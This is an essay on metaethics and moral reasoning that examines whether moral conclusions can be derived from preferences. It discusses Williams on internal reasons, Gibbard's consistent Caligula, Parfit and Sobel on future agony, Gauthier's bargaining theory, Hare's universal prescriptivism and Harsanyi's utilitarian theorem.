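Blanshard points out that if moral judgements reported the speaker's feelings, they would be almost infallible, since people rarely mistake their own feelings. And if Albert called burglary right and Brenda called it wrong, they wouldn't be contradicting each other, because each would be reporting only their own feelings. Westermarck supported his view by noting that wrongness comes in degrees, as indignation does. Blanshard replies that brightness and heat come in degrees too, and we still think of them as qualities of things.

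Westermarck may well be right about how people came to make moral judgements. Like Street's evolutionary argument, his account makes it less likely, but not impossible, that those judgements track independent truths. It also does not settle whether Albert has a reason not to steal Brenda's savings if he feels no disapproval of burglary.

### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* (1979) is the best-known defence of line 2. He calls a person's reason internal if they could come to be moved by it through sound deliberation from motives they already have. An external reason would apply to them even if such deliberation couldn't lead them to be moved by it.

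Williams thinks that a desire gives us no reason to act when it rests on a false belief. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. Besides finding means to ends, deliberation can show a man how to fit two aims into one week, or make him imagine a plan so vividly that he no longer wants to carry it out. The motives it starts from need not be selfish, and can include loyalties and commitments to other people.

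Williams takes his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If the family think he has a reason to enlist whatever he wants, they are claiming that there is an external reason. Williams argues against such claims in these steps:

1. Anything that is a reason for Owen to enlist could be the reason he acts on, and would then help to explain why he enlisted.
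2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain why he does something intentionally.
3. So a reason that doesn't depend on his present motives could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and gained a new motive.
4. To show that Owen was missing a real reason, he would have to gain this motive by deliberating correctly, and not because a rousing speech had carried him away.
5. But correct deliberation has to start from motives he already has, and if it can lead from those to enlisting, the reason was internal all along.

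Williams concludes that external reason claims are false or confused. We can call a man selfish, or say that things would be better if he changed. But if nothing in his motives could lead him to change, Williams thinks it is "bluff" to call him irrational.

The weak point is line 5. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that doubts about whether reason can motivate people depend on prior doubts about what reason requires. For example, if sound deliberation includes testing one's maxims as Kant proposed, a person may gain a motive from it that none of their earlier desires supported. Williams can ask Kantians to show that sound deliberation includes this test, but he can't rule it out merely by saying that reasons must be able to motivate. David Sobel, himself a subjectivist, accepts Korsgaard's point in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011).

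Realists go further and deny that a reason must be able to move everyone who has it. Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, describes a young Swiss guest of Hare's who read Camus and decided in despair that nothing mattered. Hare suggested that he ask what the word "matters" is for. Parfit rejects the idea that the word serves to express somebody's concern. He thinks some things matter whether or not anyone is concerned about them, and that philosophers who deny this have confused the force of a reason with its power to motivate.

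Williams doesn't defend the first premise of the subjectivist argument, that a moral conclusion gives its hearer a reason. He leaves open how "there is a reason for Albert to stop" relates to "Albert ought to stop". Someone who separates the two could accept the other premises and still hope for a proof that burglary is wrong. Albert would then be acting wrongly without ignoring any reason he has. Parfit and many other realists reject this compromise because they think a duty obviously gives a person a reason to act.

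### The consistent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard devised an example that makes line 2 hard to accept. He imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values torturing people above everything and is perfectly consistent. This Caligula knows all the facts, including exactly how his victims feel, and none of his other values gives him a motive to stop. If reasons depend on what a person cares about, he has no reason to stop.

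Street accepts this conclusion. She thinks that people's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, and that merely having values doesn't commit anyone to particular ones. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions about the case. This is reasonable up to a point, since saying that Caligula "has a reason" to torture people can sound like approval. Subjectivists can also say that *we* have excellent reasons to stop him, because we care about his victims. Most people would still say that the victims' agony is a reason for Caligula himself to stop.

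The Caligula example doesn't refute Kant or Gewirth, who would both deny that such a man could be fully consistent, so a subjectivist must first show where their arguments go wrong. If they do go wrong, the example shows how much a subjectivist has to accept.

### Hidden premises and arbitrary ones

People who say that a philosopher has "smuggled in" a value may mean that the argument relies on an unstated premise, as Searle's derivation relied on the premise that people ought to obey the rules of promising. They may also mean that the premise is arbitrary, so that nothing supports it over its rivals and someone who rejects it is making no mistake.

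A premise can be hidden without being arbitrary. A detective who infers from soil on the carpet that the gardener was in the library is assuming that the soil came from the gardener's boots, and he may be able to confirm this in a laboratory. Conversely, Sidgwick stated his axiom of benevolence openly, but a subjectivist will still call it arbitrary.

A premise isn't arbitrary just because the derivation needs it. Pigden argues in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose* that conclusions in every subject need premises about that subject, so the need for a moral premise is no evidence that moral judgements merely express emotions or commands.

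When a subjectivist finds an unstated value in Rothbard's argument, Rothbard has to state and defend it. To show that he *couldn't* defend it, the subjectivist has to claim that reasons depend on what people care about. That claim isn't a truth of logic, and no preference makes it true. Sobel admits this, and argues that subjectivism could not work otherwise, because if desires gave reasons only to people who wanted them to, the theory would be false about everyone else. Subjectivists therefore also rely on a general principle about reasons, which they have to defend just as Rothbard has to defend his values.

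### Parfit's argument from future agony

Many subjectivists are willing to say that an immoral person may have no reason to be moral. As Sobel notes, it is harder to say the same about someone's own future pain. Parfit's main argument against subjectivism, in *On What Matters*, uses this difference:

1. I know that some event will cause me agony later.
2. I might have no desire now to avoid that agony, even after I had thought about it fully and correctly.
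3. If all my reasons depend on my present desires, I would then have no reason to avoid it.
4. But I would have a reason to avoid it.
5. So not all my reasons depend on my present desires.

Parfit also imagines a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version, discussed by Street, in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having booked an agonising operation. This man resembles two people with opposed interests more than one person who overlooks an obvious reason.

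Subjectivists often appeal to informed preferences here. Sidgwick suggested that people neglect future pain because they foresee it without feeling it, and that anyone who imagined it accurately would probably want to avoid it. On this view, our reasons depend on what we would want under better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* lists several proposals for these conditions, including full information, vivid awareness, faultless deliberation and ideal virtue. Caligula already has full information, so that condition wouldn't change what he wants. Ideal virtue presumably would, but its definition already contains the moral standard, as the definition of Locke's "justice" did.

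A fully informed Anna has no need to look anything up, though the real Anna may have good reason to. Many subjectivists therefore ask instead what the informed Anna would want the real Anna to do. Sobel points out that there can then be a reason that moves nobody, because the informed Anna already knows the answer and the real Anna may not feel like looking. He concludes that the best version of subjectivism has to give up Williams's claim that a reason must be able to move the person who has it.

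Parfit's second premise is that the desire may be missing even after ideal deliberation, and Sobel grants that accurate information might not always produce it. He answers with what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if I will have a reason to get something later, I have a reason now to help bring that about. When the agony comes, I will hate it and so have a reason to escape it, which gives me a reason today to avoid it. Sobel thinks subjectivists may use this principle because it doesn't prescribe what anyone should care about.

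In 1970 the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why, if desires I will have later can give me reasons now, other people's desires can't. Sobel replies that my later desires are still mine, because I am the same person over time. Most people would accept that. But suppose a man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. If his later desires give him reasons now, he seems to have a reason to start collecting the equipment. Sobel admits that cases like this need more discussion.

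Parfit also accuses subjectivists of being arbitrary. He calls their theories "built on sand" because every chain of desire-based reasons must begin with a desire that we have no reason to have. Sobel replies that Parfit's own account of agony has a similar starting point. Parfit thinks a sensation is agony only if we intensely dislike it, and that we have no reason for this dislike, though it gives us a reason to avoid the sensation. Likewise, if I prefer the taste of one whisky to another, I need no further reason to order the one I prefer. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that nobody has yet plausibly explained such reasons of taste without appealing to desires.

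Parfit answers that likings are not desires, because we can like or dislike only what we are feeling now, whereas we can want things in the future. Sobel replies that this distinguishes likings from some desires but not all. A preference for a present taste, based on how it feels, may be the kind of desire we are best informed about. If Sobel is right, Parfit's argument shows at most that we have to consider later likes and dislikes as well as present desires. That would give the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays a reason to change his plans, but it would give Caligula one only if his later likes and dislikes favoured mercy.

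### Korsgaard on taking the means to one's ends

Most subjectivists agree that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that this principle too is a norm and needs a justification. Many people think it needs none, because anyone who really wants something and knows how to get it is already motivated to act. On that view, a man with a toothache who doesn't go to the dentist either doesn't really want to get rid of it or hasn't understood that the dentist can help.

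Korsgaard objects that nobody could then violate the principle, and a principle that nobody can violate is not a norm. Telling the man that he ought to see a dentist would only be predicting that he would go if he understood the facts, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. And if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, being predictable wouldn't make that reaction rational.

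Hume's text fits Korsgaard's description. He writes that as soon as we see that our means are insufficient, our passions give way "without any opposition", which implies that no one could see the right means and fail to take them. But people do fail, for example through fear or addiction. Korsgaard follows Kant in distinguishing wishing for something from deciding to bring it about, and thinks that deciding commits a person to taking the means. On her view, the norm comes from what it is to will something, so no desire has to supply it.

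Sobel replies that having a reason to take the means is part of having a reason to achieve the end. Even if the principle is separate, he says, a subjectivist can accept it without accepting a duty to help people in distress, because taking the means serves whatever a person cares about, and helping others may not. *Against All Reason* argues that there is no separate norm, because a satisfactory one would have to be one that people can violate and that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and no version meets both conditions.

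Korsgaard seems right that some advice about means is more than a prediction. But this doesn't lead directly to morality, since Caligula may choose perfect means to cruel ends. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if reason also requires them to have certain ends. Someone who is sure that no ends are required could conclude that nobody is required to take the means either. This is consistent, but few subjectivists would welcome it, because they could no longer say that a burglar who is determined to get in ought to use the only open window.

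## What can be derived from preferences alone

A subjectivist who finds a hidden value judgment in everyone else's premises still has to decide how to live with other people. The least controversial starting point is conditional advice, such as Kant's hypothetical imperatives.

Even this advice is easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives two examples:

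1. If you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar.
2. If you want to get drunk every evening, you shouldn't work in a bar.

"If you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar" and "If you want to get drunk every evening, you shouldn't work in a bar" can both be true. A bar job may be the only way to get drunk that often, and it may also ruin the health of someone with a weak will. Suppose Anna does want to get drunk every evening. The second sentence then implies that she shouldn't work in a bar, but nobody would take the first as a recommendation that she should. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who had objected to Searle's derivation, thought that "you want" in the first sentence stands in for an instruction, so only someone prepared to tell Anna to get drunk every evening can tell her to take the job.

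A subjectivist who adds the bridge premise that people's aims give them reasons can conclude that Anna has some reason to take the job, and perhaps a stronger reason not to if she also cares about her health. But the same premise implies that Albert has a reason to find the best way into Brenda's house, and that Brenda has a reason to buy a better lock. To derive morality from preferences, a subjectivist has to show that moral rules serve each person's own aims, or find a way to combine everybody's aims.

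### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier accepted that value is relative to the person choosing. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he holds that if a nuclear waste site in Antarctica would be safer for him than one in the county where he lived, this gives him a reason to choose Antarctica. It gives other people a reason only if they would be safer too.

Gauthier thinks it is rational simply to pursue one's own aims when nothing in the surroundings reacts to one's choice, as in a perfectly competitive market, where each buyer takes the prices as fixed. The trouble starts when people have to allow for each other's choices. Suppose Albert and Brenda are neighbouring farmers, and help with the harvest is worth 5 to whoever gets it and costs 2 to whoever gives it:

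| | Brenda helps | Brenda stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Albert helps | Albert 3, Brenda 3 | Albert −2, Brenda 5 |
| Albert stays at home | Albert 5, Brenda −2 | Albert 0, Brenda 0 |

Whatever Brenda does, Albert is 2 better off staying at home, and the same is true of her. So if both maximise, both stay at home and get nothing, when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that people do better as "constrained maximisers", who keep their agreements with others who are ready to do the same.

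They also need to agree on terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, Gauthier measures what each person concedes against the most that person could have gained, and chooses the terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible. If a joint project earns £100 and either partner could in principle take it all, they should split it equally, because any other division makes one of them give up more than half. Nobody has to judge whether Albert enjoys money more than Brenda does, since doubling every number on his scale would leave the proportions the same. Gauthier also bars people from bringing to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off.

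Critics suspect that this last condition brings in a moral value. Without it, a bully could bargain from strength, producing what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier answers that people will not reliably keep an agreement if others coerced them into a weak position beforehand. That is often true, but a strong enough bully can enforce his terms without their willing cooperation.

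The American philosopher Jean Hampton raised a similar problem for Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whom Gauthier drew. If self-interest stops people cooperating before they make an agreement, it will also tempt them to break it afterwards. Gauthier's constrained maximisers avoid this as long as other people can tell who is trustworthy, but someone who can convincingly fake trustworthiness does better still. In 2013 Gauthier revised his account of rationality, so that rational people look for an outcome in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. This removes the temptation to cheat, but it is a new principle of rationality, and a person who only wants to achieve his own aims need not accept it.

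The bargain also covers only people who can offer something or at least cause trouble, which excludes some severely disabled people. Lawrence Becker proposed that everyone could gain from insurance against disability. But Gauthier's bargainers know whether they are disabled, so healthy bargainers would have little reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on care contribute by trusting their carers, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. This would bring more people into the agreement, but it makes their claim to care depend on how useful their trust is.

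Animals can't bargain. Andrew Cohen suggests that Bob could refuse to make any agreement with Jane unless she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Rosko is then safe because someone with bargaining power loves him, but a stray would have no such protection.

### Hare on the meaning of "ought"

Hare tried to combine everyone's preferences, including those of people with no power, by analysing what it means to say "ought". Suppose, in an example adapted from his 1963 work, that Albert owes money to Brenda, Brenda owes money to a third person, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If Brenda merely decides to have Albert locked up, we may have no argument against her. If she says that she *ought* to, she implies that her own creditor ought to do the same to her, which she probably does not want. Even if she had no debts, she would have to accept the principle for the imaginary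 case in which she is in Albert's position.

By 1981 Hare had turned this into an argument for utilitarianism:

1. To say "I ought to do this" is to prescribe the same act for every situation like this one, whichever of the people in it I might be.
2. So I have to consider being each person affected, with that person's preferences in place of mine.
3. To think of someone as *me* is already to prescribe that their preferences be satisfied, other things being equal.
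4. So I have to give each preference the weight it would have if it were mine, which depends on its strength and not on who has it.
5. So I ought to do whatever satisfies people's preferences most, taking everyone together.

Hare presents line 3 as a claim about the meaning of "I", but it is hard to believe. I can imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo, and know how badly he wanted to win, while still prescribing that men like him should lose. Hare would answer that Napoleon's wishes are only some of those I have to weigh. But that assumes I must weigh everybody's wishes equally, which is what he set out to prove. Adding the preferences together is a further step, because someone who considered every position might prefer to protect whoever would be worst off, as Rawls did.

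Equal weight therefore comes from Hare's account of "ought". A Kantian who thinks we ought not to lie, even when a lie would satisfy more preferences, does not seem to be misusing the word. Hare replied that if we change the meanings of our words, we change the questions we are asking. But then a person can ask what to do in a sense that does not assume equal weight. Hare accepted that anyone can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgements.

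Later defenders have claimed less for the analysis of language. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, accepts Mackie's point that the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian and supplements Hare's analysis with some of Mackie's own arguments. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, keeps a restricted version of Hare's argument that limits the moral judgements people can make but does not establish utilitarianism on its own.

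### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about preferences between prospects, which are options with uncertain outcomes. He needed no theory of the word "ought" to prove it.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to show how such preferences yield numbers. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least, and we score them 1 and 0. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has a utility of 0.7. Expected utility theory states conditions under which this method works for everything a person might choose. For example, the person must be able to compare any two prospects, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The utility of a gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their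 probabilities.

Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory.
2. So do the social preferences, which are a moral observer's judgements about which prospects are better overall.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

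It follows that the observer ranks prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where every weight *a* is positive. In the 1955 version, which Mongin (1994) calls one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the third condition covers only indifference. The formula is then the same apart from an added constant, but some of the weights could be zero or negative.

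The sum comes from the way probabilities combine. Suppose Albert's favourite fruit is the apple, Brenda's is the strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin decides whether they both get their favourite or both get a coconut. In another, it decides which of them gets their favourite, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting their favourite in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the two, and by the third condition the observer is too. If we score two coconuts as 0, the first lottery is worth half the value of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the value of pleasing Albert alone plus half the value of pleasing Brenda alone. So pleasing both must be worth as much as pleasing Albert plus pleasing Brenda.

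The theorem does not fix the weights, as a simple example shows:

| | Albert | Brenda | Sum | Brenda, scale doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The first option ranks higher on the original scales, but the second ranks higher once we double Brenda's. Doubling her scale doesn't change what she prefers or which gambles she would accept, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. An observer could keep the original ranking by halving her weight, but the theorem gives no reason to choose one ranking over the other. Even an observer who counts Albert's utility a thousand times as heavily as Brenda's can satisfy all three conditions.

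To choose the weights, we need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, eds., 1982), Harsanyi points out that people do this all the time, for instance when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip decides who needs it most. We imagine being in another person's position with their tastes and upbringing, and assume that, after allowing for such differences, their reactions are much like ours. No observation can test that assumption, but Harsanyi says we rely on the same one when we believe that other people are conscious and not robots. This is a good reply to anyone who calls all such comparisons meaningless, but it supports rough comparisons better than exact ones. I can be confident that a starving man wants a meal more than I want a second pudding, but not that one of Brenda's units equals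 exactly two of Albert's.

Even with a common scale, somebody could give Albert's preferences extra weight. Harsanyi rules this out with a separate axiom that the observer must treat everyone equally. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This is a moral premise, close to Sidgwick's claim about the point of view of the universe. A father who cares more about his own children can reject it without having inconsistent preferences.

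The economist Amartya Sen also doubted that Harsanyi's utilities measure how well off people are. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about risking it. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have only about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Adding up utilities therefore favours the worse off, which a classical utilitarian does not want. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen by extending a utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes to gambles, but their argument assumes the original ranking.

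A subjectivist who cares about preferences rather than a separate quantity of well-being can ignore Sen's objection, but must then defend measuring how much people want things by the risks they would accept to get them. Harsanyi argues that someone who risks their life to escape a government that bars them from university probably wants an education very badly. That seems right, though people may also differ in how much they dislike risk itself.

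### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, which would raise either Albert's or Brenda's utility from 0 to 1. If Albert gets it, total utility is 1. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is again 1. Harsanyi's observer must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply giving Albert the medicine, but many people think the toss is better because it gives Brenda a fair chance.

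Harsanyi's defenders can reply that Brenda is worse off if she never had a chance of getting the medicine than if she lost a fair toss for it. Her utility is then lower when Albert is given the medicine without a toss, so the toss scores higher. This reply works if Brenda minds how she lost. If neither she nor anyone else does, adding up preferences gives no reason to toss the coin. Someone who still thinks she ought to have a chance is appealing to fairness, regardless of what the people affected want.

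### Malicious and adapted preferences

A sum of preferences also includes some that most people think should not count. Sen and Bernard Williams imagine a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If his wish is stronger than hers, keeping the book from her gives the higher total.

Hare considered a much worse case, a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews is strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause. He accepted that the desire ought then to be satisfied, but replied that no actual Nazi wanted anything that intensely, and that our moral intuitions are not designed for such fantastic cases. This reply is weaker against a crowd, because no one in it needs an intense desire. If enough spectators each mildly enjoy a man's torture, their preferences could together outweigh his.

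Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. In his view, moral duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige me to help him hurt another. This is a judgement about which preferences deserve to count, though few people would disagree with it. Gibbard's Caligula is consistent and fully informed, so the only ground for ignoring his wishes is that they are cruel. The exclusion also conflicts with the theorem's third condition, under which a malicious preference settles the matter whenever everyone else is indifferent.

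Other preferences seem suspect because of how people acquired them. Sen and Williams observe that someone living under a harsh regime may not have the courage even to want freedom. Susan Dimock points out that many cultures train girls to put other people's well-being before their own. A bargain based on such preferences would exploit women who had learned to ask for little.

Harsanyi would count only informed preferences. This excludes preferences based on mistakes, but a woman may understand exactly how her upbringing shaped her and still put her family first. If she wishes it had shaped her differently, a subjectivist can appeal to that wish to discount her preference. Otherwise, anyone who discounts it is relying on a standard that is not hers.

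### Whose values are these?

As Hołówka objected, even a perfect count of preferences does not show what people's obligations are. A utilitarian must also assume that we ought to satisfy preferences as far as possible, that everyone's count equally, and that cruel ones don't count. Gauthier needs only two weaker premises, that people's aims give them reasons and that nobody may profit in the bargain from having harmed others, but his conclusions protect fewer people.

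Subjectivists can accept any of these premises as statements of what they care about. Suppose Anna cares equally about everyone and wants her choices between risky options to be consistent. If she also accepts Harsanyi's third condition, she can learn from his theorem that she has to add up people's utilities, which she might not have guessed. This advice is also conditional, and she isn't hiding a moral assumption, because she admits that the values it depends on are her own. She can't tell Caligula that he has overlooked a reason, and as a subjectivist she doesn't expect to be able to.

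Few people care about everyone equally, though. Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences, which favour their family and friends, from their moral preferences, which are impartial but may guide their thinking only at "possibly very rare" moments. If reasons depend on what a person cares about, both kinds of preference give Anna reasons. She may agree that the impartial total would be higher if she gave her savings to strangers, and still have more reason to spend them on her daughter's education. A subjectivist who insists that she ought to give the savings away anyway would need something like Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence.
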